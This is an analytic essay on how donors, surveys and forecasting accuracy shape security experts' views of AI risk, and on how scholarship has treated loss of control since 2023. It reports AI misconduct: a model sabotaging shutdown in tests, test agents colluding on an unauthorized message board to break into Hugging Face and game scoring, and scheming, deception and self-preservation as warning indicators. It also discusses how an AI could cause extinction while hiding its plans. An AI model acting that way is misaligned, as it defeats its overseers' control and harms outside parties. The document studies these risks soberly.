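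Outright censorship was rare, but one researcher resigned after a think tank canceled an entire project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed when a government withdrew its funding, which the researcher attributed to critical work on nuclear deterrence.

Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. One said colleagues had advised against writing about government militarism and suggested "what the terrorists are doing instead". A former government grant manager said analysts knew they might get no more money if they were "very disloyal".

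Egeland and Pelopidas think the most important kind of influence is filtering, in which donors decide who gets to do research. An analyst may believe everything they write and still have the job only because a donor liked those beliefs. One interviewee argued that donors can control the debate by choosing the questions, without dictating the answers.

Suppose a field has 100 analysts, of whom 90 study rivalry with China and 10 study loss of control. If a foundation pays for 20 new positions on loss of control and a defense ministry pays for 30 on China, the share working on loss of control doubles from 10 to 20 percent. An official who counted reports might conclude that experts had become twice as worried about loss of control, even though nobody had changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

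The study's interviewees were not a representative sample, and Egeland and Pelopidas didn't compare the conclusions of think tanks that took the money with those of similar think tanks that didn't. They say their evidence makes the theory plausible but doesn't prove it. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a shorter account for general readers, they add that they value much of the work these think tanks do.

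Money can influence AI research in much the same ways as nuclear weapons research, since some of the same think tanks are involved and they still rely on grants for particular projects. But the nuclear case is a poor guide to the direction of that influence. Egeland and Pelopidas found that donors who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave a minuscule amount by comparison, whereas in AI, a foundation worried about catastrophe is among the largest donors to both CNAS and the Atlantic Council.

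### Looking for bias

Abraham and colleagues repeat RAND's assurance that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". RAND's record lends this some support, since a think tank controlled by its donors would seldom publish work that contradicts them. RAND helped commission the chapter in which James Fearon doubts that AGI would upend nuclear deterrence, and published it in a volume that names Tallinn and Open Philanthropy as donors. RAND researchers also wrote the first detailed strategic critique of MAIM, a proposal whose lead author runs the Center for AI Safety. That center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so one of the foundation's grantees was criticizing the work of another.

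Both examples suggest that funders don't simply dictate researchers' conclusions, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. People who fear superintelligence disagree about MAIM themselves, so a critique of it needn't offend funders who share that fear. Fearon worries most about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, especially pathogens, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10 million to study biosecurity.

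Even a think tank biased toward its donors will publish some reports that contradict them. Suppose an independent think tank contradicts its donors in 30 percent of its reports and a biased one does so in 10 percent. Over 20 reports, the independent one is almost certain to contradict its donors at least once, and the biased one has an 88 percent chance of doing so. A couple of contrary reports can therefore rule out complete donor control, but they are very weak evidence against a mild bias.

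It is more informative to check whether researchers changed their views after they got the money. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS a grant for Paul Scharre's work, and Scharre later called for licensing advanced AI. But he had already warned in 2019 that racing to deploy unsafe AI was a greater danger than falling behind. The foundation probably chose someone whose concerns it already shared, rather than paying him to change his views.

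CSET allows a different comparison because its funding changed. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its early money but doesn't appear among its donors for 2025. The early work that CSET singles out is a paper on why AI chips matter, and its plans for 2026 include more research on the most advanced AI. If the foundation had dictated the agenda, CSET should have started with loss of control of AI and moved away from it later. CSET's record is therefore evidence that the foundation didn't tightly control its agenda, though earlier grants may still have been paying for some work in 2025, and a foundation worried about dangerous AI has its own reasons to care about who gets chips.

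The field's older ideas seem enough to explain why it puts misuse and war first, though think-tank money may reinforce that ranking. If the money were the explanation, scholars writing for academic journals should rank the dangers differently, but reviews of the academic literature find that it too has mostly been about states, weapons and disinformation.

The evidence that donors affect the choice of topics is much stronger. RAND's AGI initiative is funded partly by people worried about advanced AI, and it would probably be much smaller without their gifts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported and partnered in the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The survey included questions for security professionals about AI beyond human control and about catastrophes that kill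 at least 10 million people. A survey for a weapons company might well have left those questions out. Respondents still ranked misuse by adversaries as the top threat, so helping to get a question asked doesn't guarantee a sponsor the answer it might have expected.

For a better test, researchers could take a random sample of reports, hide the authors and donors, and have readers score how seriously each report treats China, misuse and loss of control. They could then compare each author's reports from before and after a grant. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

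### Where donors disagree, and where they don't

Defense ministries, arms manufacturers and SCSP give analysts reasons to study rivalry with China, while Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute give them reasons to study loss of control. CNAS takes money from both the Pentagon and Coefficient Giving, which should make it harder for either to punish an unwelcome finding. One analyst in the nuclear study thought that having many donors increased intellectual freedom, but another thought it led to watered-down reports that offended nobody.

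Bias may be harder to notice when funders agree on what to study. Almost any of them could support research on terrorists who use AI. Defense ministries already prepare for terrorism, philanthropies pay for biosecurity, and an AI company can promise to keep criminals from using its models without admitting that it might lose control of the models. This could be one reason misuse ranks so high, although Fearon gives arguments for his ranking that are unrelated to funding.

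Limits on selling advanced chips to China also appeal both to officials who want to hold China back and to people who want fewer developers able to build dangerous AI. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. An analyst who thought the limits were a mistake might find Nvidia, which sells the chips, a more sympathetic donor. Nvidia gives to both CNAS and CSET, but it gave CNAS less than $100,000, while Coefficient Giving gave CNAS at least five times as much.

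## What security professionals say about AI, and how accurate they tend to be

What security professionals publish depends partly on what donors will pay for, so it is an imperfect guide to what they believe. Researchers can also ask them directly in surveys. The most detailed one on AI is the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of September 2026, which the Future of Life Institute supported. It is useful evidence of what worries American officials, but its value for predicting what AI will do depends on how accurate such people's judgments usually are.

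### Who answered, and what they said

The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former National Security Council staff. Everyone answered the general sections, and people with relevant expertise could also answer sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

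| Subject | Main results | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| **Top three AI threats to US national security** | Misuse by adversaries, 72%; automated disinformation, 51%; security flaws in AI systems, 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% | All |
| **When AGI will arrive** | Median best guess 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 | All |
| **Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years** | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% | All |
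| **Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050** | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% | All |
| **AI's effect on cyber offense and defense** | 57% expect it to favor attackers | 42, mostly cybersecurity experts |
| **AI's effect on biological and chemical offense and defense** | 52% expect it to favor attackers | 25, mostly weapons experts |

The respondents are not a representative sample of security professionals. The institute found them through its own networks and asked them to suggest others, so they probably take AI's dangers more seriously than their colleagues do. About 93 percent had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. Everyone saw the possible answers in the same order, which may have favored the ones near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some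 pressure to sound responsible.

The specialist sections also had few respondents. The 57 percent who expect AI to favor cyber attackers are 24 people, and each respondent in the section on biological and chemical weapons accounts for four percentage points.

The survey opened a few weeks after Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that she is sure such incidents would have influenced the results.

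### What the 33 percent means

The same press release states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 percent is instead the median of the probabilities respondents gave, so at least half of them thought it probably wouldn't happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event and described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen, which is hard to reconcile with that median.

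A poll of IR scholars shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers. In *Snap Poll 22 Report*, Peterson, Powers and Tierney (2025) asked one group whether China would use military force against Taiwan in the next year. Only 5 percent said yes, 59 percent said no, and the rest didn't know. The other group, asked how likely this was, gave an average answer of 30 percent. A group can therefore give an event a fairly high probability even if hardly anyone in it would predict the event.

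The press release for the AI survey may be roughly right if read as a count of respondents, though only by luck. At least a quarter of respondents put the probability of loss of control at 75 percent or higher, and no more than half put it above 33 percent. The share who thought it more likely than not must therefore be between a quarter and a half.

The institute also describes the question in two ways. The full report refers to AI that "operates outside human control", while the press release adds that there would be "no way to regain it". The break-in at Hugging Face might fit the first description but not the second. If some respondents were thinking of a brief escape and others of a permanent one, that would help explain why their answers were so far apart.

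Most respondents seem to think people could survive a loss of control. For example, someone might see a 33 percent chance of a loss of control within ten years and a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050. Those estimates imply that at most about one in eight such losses of control would lead to such a catastrophe by 2050. More than half of the respondents also put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct in the next 50 years below 1 percent. People who work on AI safety often use "loss of control" to mean something close to the end of human power, so a security official who gives it the same probability as they do may be much less alarmed.

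### How misuse can come first

The survey's ranking shows which threats respondents put ahead of others, but not how large they think each one is. Someone who saw a 60 percent chance of a serious attack using AI and a 33 percent chance of losing control of AI would rank misuse first and still have good reason to worry about both.

At least 11 percent of respondents must have worried about both, since 72 percent put misuse in their top three and 39 percent put the gradual ceding of agency there. The question's wording may also have led more people to choose misuse, because asking about threats to "U.S. national security" brings foreign enemies to mind, and most of these respondents spent their careers thinking about them. The field's older ideas about capability and intent may have had the same effect.

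Other answers show more directly that respondents take loss of control seriously. About 87 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance of happening within ten years. None of the 42 people in the cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace, and almost half said it would depend entirely on how people had implemented the system. Respondents split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although leading AI companies are working hard to build it.

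They agreed less about what to do. About 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but they rated international coordination lowest among ways to reduce catastrophic risk and model testing highest. Arms control scholars often have similar doubts, favoring the idea of a treaty but being less confident about its chances.

The institute gives most prominence to its finding that 61 percent of respondents thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the highest level society should accept in exchange for leadership in AI. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, so the risk may not have exceeded their limit. The other 25 put the risk clearly above their limit. A quarter of those who answered the question about acceptable risk were too uncertain to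 name a limit.

### What other surveys asked

The Taiwan question came from the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary. According to TRIP's *Snap Poll Methodology*, the project polls IR scholars at American universities two or three times a year to inform public debate. In May 2025 it contacted 5,332 of them, and 726 replied.

That poll covered tariffs, foreign aid, climate policy and the chance of war with China or Russia, but not AI. *Snap Poll 19 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) covers campus protests, trade, nuclear use, Ukraine and the presidential election, and *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers the Iran war. Snap polls follow the news, and TRIP also runs longer faculty surveys, so it may have asked about AI elsewhere. But these polls don't measure how many IR scholars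 worry about losing control of AI.

The Atlantic Council's annual survey covers a more international group. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries, who answered in November and December 2025. The survey defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task", and about 58 percent of respondents expected it by 2036. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, which used a similar definition, 80 percent expected AGI by 2035. Its respondents were more involved with AI and answered about half a year later, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

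The Atlantic Council's respondents were also fairly optimistic about AI. Some 56 percent expected it to have a good effect on world affairs over the decade, and 32 percent expected a bad one. This optimism is compatible with fear of losing control of AI, since a person can expect AI to go well on balance and still see a serious chance of disaster.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank and membership organization, ran a survey in spring 2026 that opened on the same day as the institute's. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, mostly from people in North America. More than 80 percent of respondents expected AI rules to be fragmented in 2035. Respondents split almost evenly between those who thought two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI and those who thought dozens would, and few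 chose a number in between. Among those who gave their backgrounds, 73 percent considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent with technical developments in AI.

Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that losing control of autonomous military systems would make conflict between great powers more likely, as would faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. A question like this measures fear of a war that AI might set off, so it can't show how many respondents also fear the AI itself.

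None of the senior security leaders interviewed for the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues was confident that they could predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Another interviewee thought officials had plenty of information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it, and wanted them to use it more themselves.

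These leaders mostly warned about what people might do with AI, such as make biological weapons, fight wars that seem to carry no risk, or spy on whole populations. They also feared that governments would remove human judgment from critical decisions, which is close to the "ceding agency" option in the institute's survey. But the two sources aren't fully independent, because Shanahan also co-wrote the foreword to the institute's report.

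It is hard to tell whether AI researchers are more worried than these officials. The institute points to surveys of researchers on similar subjects, but it used its own definition of AGI and its own threshold for a catastrophe, so a difference in the numbers could come from the wording. It also says its respondents' AGI dates are close to those of professional forecasters. But one of the two forecasts it cites, from the prediction site Metaculus, is for a "weakly general" AI system, a lower bar than human-level ability in every domain. On biology, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave her impression at the launch event that there was more agreement about the risk of AI-assisted weapons among the respondents than among the biologists and model builders she talks to.

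### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing whether political experts could predict events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. They typically estimated the probabilities that something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay the same.

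The average expert's forecasts were about as accurate as random guessing, and simple rules that extended past trends did better. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Accuracy depended more on how experts reasoned than on their specialty. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more easily. A scholar who applies a single theory to every question about AI, such as neorealism or the view that an arms race is inevitable, would be a hedgehog.

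Tetlock also found that experts have trouble learning from mistakes, because they take full credit for forecasts that come true and explain away the ones that don't. Someone who wrongly predicted AGI by 2032 could say that it almost happened, or that a financial crisis delayed it.

He later helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world politics. A small group of "superforecasters" did very well. Participants as a whole were moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time. But most participants weren't officials. Officials might be better judges because they assess world politics for a living, or they might be too cautious because a mistake could damage their careers.

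### Two thousand officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 officials with surveys given between 2015 and 2023 at four colleges for officers and officials in the United States, Canada and Europe. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving in the military. Most classes had participation rates above 90 percent, so the results don't depend on who chose to volunteer.

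Each official considered 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Fewer were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Friedman measured calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people assign to statements match how often those statements are true. If a well-calibrated official gives each of 100 statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about 90 of them will be true. In the study, only 57 percent of the statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true.

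Researchers often score such estimates by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. The official's estimates of 0.9 are off by 0.1 for each of the 57 true statements and by 0.9 for each of the 43 false ones, so her average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354. If she had said 50 percent every time, she would have scored 0.25. She may well know something about the subject, but her overconfidence worsens her score by more than her knowledge improves it.

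The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent to every question. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but 96 percent would have improved their scores by being less certain in every answer. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

They were also too ready to believe the statement in a question. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, a smaller error than the one they made at 90 percent. To check that this didn't come from the choice of statements, Friedman gave some officials the reverse of a question that others received. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages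 should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110.

Officials who spent about two minutes reading a warning that earlier classes had been badly overconfident scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better). That is a good improvement for such a short warning, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

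These numbers may not apply directly to official decisions. Answering a quiz takes much less effort than preparing an intelligence report, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition. People also tend to look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Studies of real intelligence work have given mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, for example, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Careful procedures and colleagues' criticism may therefore correct much of the bias, or even overcorrect it.

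But the institute's survey was much more like Friedman's quizzes than like an intelligence report. With over 70 questions to answer in 30 to 50 minutes, few respondents can have spent long on any one number. Friedman's officials were also at least as overconfident when making forecasts as when judging facts.

### What this means for forecasts about AI

The AGI dates are probably too precise. The median respondent was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. Overconfident people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so it would not be very surprising if AGI arrived after 2040 or well before 2032. Seventeen respondents also had trouble expressing their uncertainty and gave inconsistent dates, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their 50 percent date.

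The wording of the question about loss of control may have pushed the answers up a little. Judging by Friedman's results with reversed questions, if the institute had asked half its respondents for the chance that AI would stay under human control, the two groups' average answers might have added up to around 110 percent. Splitting the extra 10 points evenly would lower an estimate of 33 percent to about 28. This adjustment is rough, and much too small to make the danger look negligible.

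Small probabilities are harder to correct. Statements that Friedman's officials gave a 10 percent chance turned out to be true 32 percent of the time, but that doesn't mean a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe should be raised to 20 or 30 percent. Many of the statements in his surveys were true, whereas disasters that kill 10 million people are rare. The respondents who put the chance of extinction below 1 percent don't offer much comfort either, because nobody has checked whether security officials can tell a risk of one in 200 from one in 20.

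Asking more people of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because averaging only cancels out errors that differ from person to person. Friedman's figure of 110 percent was itself an average over many officials. The institute's respondents read much of the same news and often know one another, so they could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters' accuracy would be easier to judge if surveys asked more questions that can be settled soon. Someone who predicts a loss of control within ten years may not learn until 2036 whether they were right. A survey could also ask for the chance that an AI company will report, within a year, that its agents have broken into another company's systems. OpenAI reported this on July 21, 2026, six days after the institute's survey closed. If respondents had answered such a question, researchers could already compare their forecasts with what happened,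 and would have a better idea whose longer-range forecasts to trust.

Some decisions don't require an accurate forecast. If research on shutting down an escaped AI is worth funding whenever the chance of needing it is above 5 percent, it is worth funding whether the true chance is 10 percent or 33. Decisions about sabotage and preventive attack do require accuracy, because a false alarm could start a war. If a president's advisers were 90 percent sure that a rival was about to reach superintelligence, and were no better calibrated than the officials in Friedman's study, the real odds could be only slightly better than even.

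## How loss of control entered security scholarship after 2023

A few years ago, a survey question about AI escaping human control would have seemed odd to most security specialists. AI researchers brought the danger into public debate in 2023. In March, thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on the most advanced models. In May, many of the best-known AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Nuclear war is the danger security scholars know best, so the comparison was hard for them to ignore. Their responses differ a lot depending on where they publish.

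### From magazines to think tanks

Policy magazines reacted within months. *Foreign Affairs* published "How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe" by Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre in August 2023, and an essay on AI arms control by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison in October. The older interest in rivalry continued alongside this concern about AI. Allison has also written that the United States "can compete—and win" against China in AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

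By 2026 some policy writers treated loss of control as seriously as misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein warns that terrorists may use AI to make weapons. He calls it equally ominous that models deceive people and try to go rogue. He wants the leading AI companies to agree on common safety tests, pay for a joint research center, and recruit veterans of efforts to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons, though he admits this is a long shot. Other magazine essays still leave control out of their main questions. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by asking whether AI is heading for superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and what China wants.

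Think tanks started later but went into more detail. In May 2024 RAND posted *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper from *Science* that warns of an "irreversible loss of human control". In 2025 RAND's researchers began publishing their own studies, starting with Mitre and Predd's list of five problems. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control scenarios. By December, CNAS (2025) was warning that a superintelligence could "escape human control entirely".

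### What it would take to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk applies only the capability half of the usual threat test to AI, setting aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and examining whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

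Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. But it thought an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause extinction if an AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, though deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale might.

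In every scenario, the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to get people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing, which gives governments specific things to protect and monitor. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. He opposes shutting down AI development because people greatly value its benefits.

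The requirement that the AI have extinction as its goal is the most doubtful of the four. An AI that changed the atmosphere to suit its factories could kill everyone without aiming to, as the engineer in Hawking's comparison kills the ants by flooding their anthill.

The study also assumes that an AI would have to complete the physical tasks while people were still in charge. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that these tasks would be much easier once an AI ruled a population, because it could order some of its subjects to build weapons under a false pretext and would have no deadline.

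Extinction is also a very high threshold for a security study. An all-out nuclear war would probably not meet it, although RAND has spent much of its history trying to prevent one. A world in which people survived but permanently lost control to AI would not meet it either.

### Planning for the emergency

Other RAND researchers start by assuming that prevention has failed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control much as governments treat natural disasters. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They focus on essential services and infrastructure, and they want governments to write emergency protocols in advance.

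This approach lets planners prepare without knowing the AI's goals. But unlike a flood, a capable AI might read their plans, so emergency planners would also need some of the secrecy and deception that military planners are used to.

In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer examined the assumptions, uncertainties and trade-offs behind technical measures the United States could take by itself, at short notice and with worldwide reach, if a rogue AI were causing a catastrophe. He found that all of them had significant limitations and risks. He deliberately left out local and nontechnical measures, so his findings don't rule out every response, but they are a good reason not to rely on a drastic last-minute remedy.

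Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises reached a similar conclusion. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before any crisis. This only weakly confirms Vermeer's findings, since he helped write the report on the exercises.

### Watching for warning signs

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment, then watched for those actions. Analysts call this method "indications and warning". An indicator is an item on the list, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies the method to AI.

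The work began when a group of AI developers, safety researchers and policy experts asked whether there had already been warning shots of a loss of control, how to recognize them, and how to explain them to policymakers. The institute held four closed meetings between April and October 2025, interviewed researchers and engineers, and ran two tabletop exercises.

The main change was to the definition. The US military defines an indicator as information that reflects an adversary's intention or capability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it as any behavior by an AI system that could signal progress toward a loss of control, so analysts don't need an enemy or a motive. They propose seven indicators:

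- scheming, in which a system pursues its own goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- obtaining access or resources without permission
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong elsewhere
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned during use

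In one example of goal misgeneralization, a game-playing agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. As an example of self-preservation, the institute cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

The institute then proposes a scale of warning levels, modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

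| Level | What analysts would see |
|---|---|
| **0** | No indications anywhere |
| **1** | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| **2** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| **3** | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| **4** | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
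| **5** | Control has failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. But they report that the indicators have appeared in products people were using as well as in experiments, which means at least level 2 on their scale.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to armies. Cold War analysts could study how earlier wars had started, but nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control, so nobody knows which of the seven behaviors would precede it. Some of the evidence also fits the categories loosely. The institute cites a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, and treats these flaws as goal misgeneralization. People write insecure code too, and a warning system that counts ordinary mistakes will raise many false alarms.

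AI systems that can recognize a test may also hide the behavior analysts are looking for. Intelligence agencies have long dealt with enemies who camouflage their preparations, and the institute's experts sensibly conclude that monitoring should continue after AI systems are released.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a few months after the institute published its scale, was a difficult case for the scale. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

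An analyst could put this case at level 1, because the agents were taking part in a controlled test. Another could put it at level 4, because the agents gained access without permission, coordinated with one another to get around human control, and pursued a score in a way their developers had not intended. Those are arguably three indicators, and the victim was an outside company. The scale doesn't make clear whether a case has to show every indicator listed for a level, and it combines where something happened with how serious it was. The choice of level would matter a great deal to a government that planned to respond automatically at level 4.

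The incident is also relevant to Simon Goldstein's argument that AI systems without a government could organize themselves well enough to fight a war. The message board used by hundreds of agents is some evidence that AI systems can organize. But the agents were cooperating on one narrow task, and sustaining a war against people trying to stop them would be much harder.

Security writers have made limited use of the case so far. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations by METR, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only in a footnote. CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, one day after METR and OpenAI released their reports, which left no time to take them into account. Peer-reviewed journals publish even more slowly, so it is too early to judge the field's response from them.

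### Three dangers of a race

The fullest argument that IR scholars should study loss of control is an October 2026 preprint by Matthew Rendall, an IR scholar, and two philosophers, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung. They argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger the United States in three ways: the country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and IR scholars have largely left it unexamined because they have focused on narrow AI.

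Besides taking time and money from safety research, a race would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. It would also encourage secrecy, so the public would have less chance to debate the risks. The least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects to develop AGI in 37 countries. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous superintelligence, the chance that at least one did would be about 52 percent. The real figure could be much lower, since few of those projects have the money or chips to build a superintelligence, but the example shows why it isn't enough for most developers to be careful.

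Rendall and colleagues doubt that a full race has begun. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips, even allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware if it were sure that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. But Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one.

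Some scholars suggest that any country that learns how to align AI should share its methods, even with rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, just as none wanted a rogue officer to fire a missile.

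The comparison is good but incomplete, because a lock only makes a bomb safer, whereas alignment also makes an AI more useful to whoever owns it. Rendall and colleagues accept that an aligned AI could still lead to catastrophe if it served a state bent on power. Sharing alignment methods would reduce the danger of losing control, but it could also help a rival pull ahead, and a government that trusted its AI more might race harder. Sharing makes most sense if losing control is the greatest of these three dangers, which many security scholars don't yet accept.

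### A chapter, a caveat or a changed theory?

Hal Brands's *Geopolitics of AI* (Johns Hopkins University Press, 2026) is a good example of how academic strategists now approach AI. Alnajar, who reviewed it, considers it the most serious single volume yet on AI's strategic stakes. Its 18 chapters cover crisis escalation, export controls and cyber operations, among other subjects. Brands argues that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Mark Leonard objects that AI will become a cheap commodity, which would wipe out any lead. Alnajar's review doesn't mention loss of control, though a short review may omit parts of a long book. Brands's thesis depends on whether Americans can control the AI they build, because a lead would not provide much stability if they couldn't.

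"Control" can also refer to the competition over AI rather than to the AI itself. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers. He means that neither race is meaningfully regulated, so only money and physical limits hold them back.

The leading journals offer less on loss of control. Goldfarb and Lindsay's article in *International Security* treats AI as a tool for prediction. In 2018, *Survival* published Kenneth Payne's early doubts about AI's ability to understand other minds. In their section on alignment, Rendall and colleagues cite nothing from *International Security*, *Survival* or *International Affairs*. Most of their sources there are by philosophers and AI researchers. The only strategic studies journal article they cite in that section, by Kareem Ayoub and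 Payne, dates from 2016. One paper's footnotes don't cover the whole literature, and these journals may have published relevant work that Rendall and colleagues didn't need. But they were writing for IR scholars and had good reason to cite the field's own research on loss of control if they knew of any.

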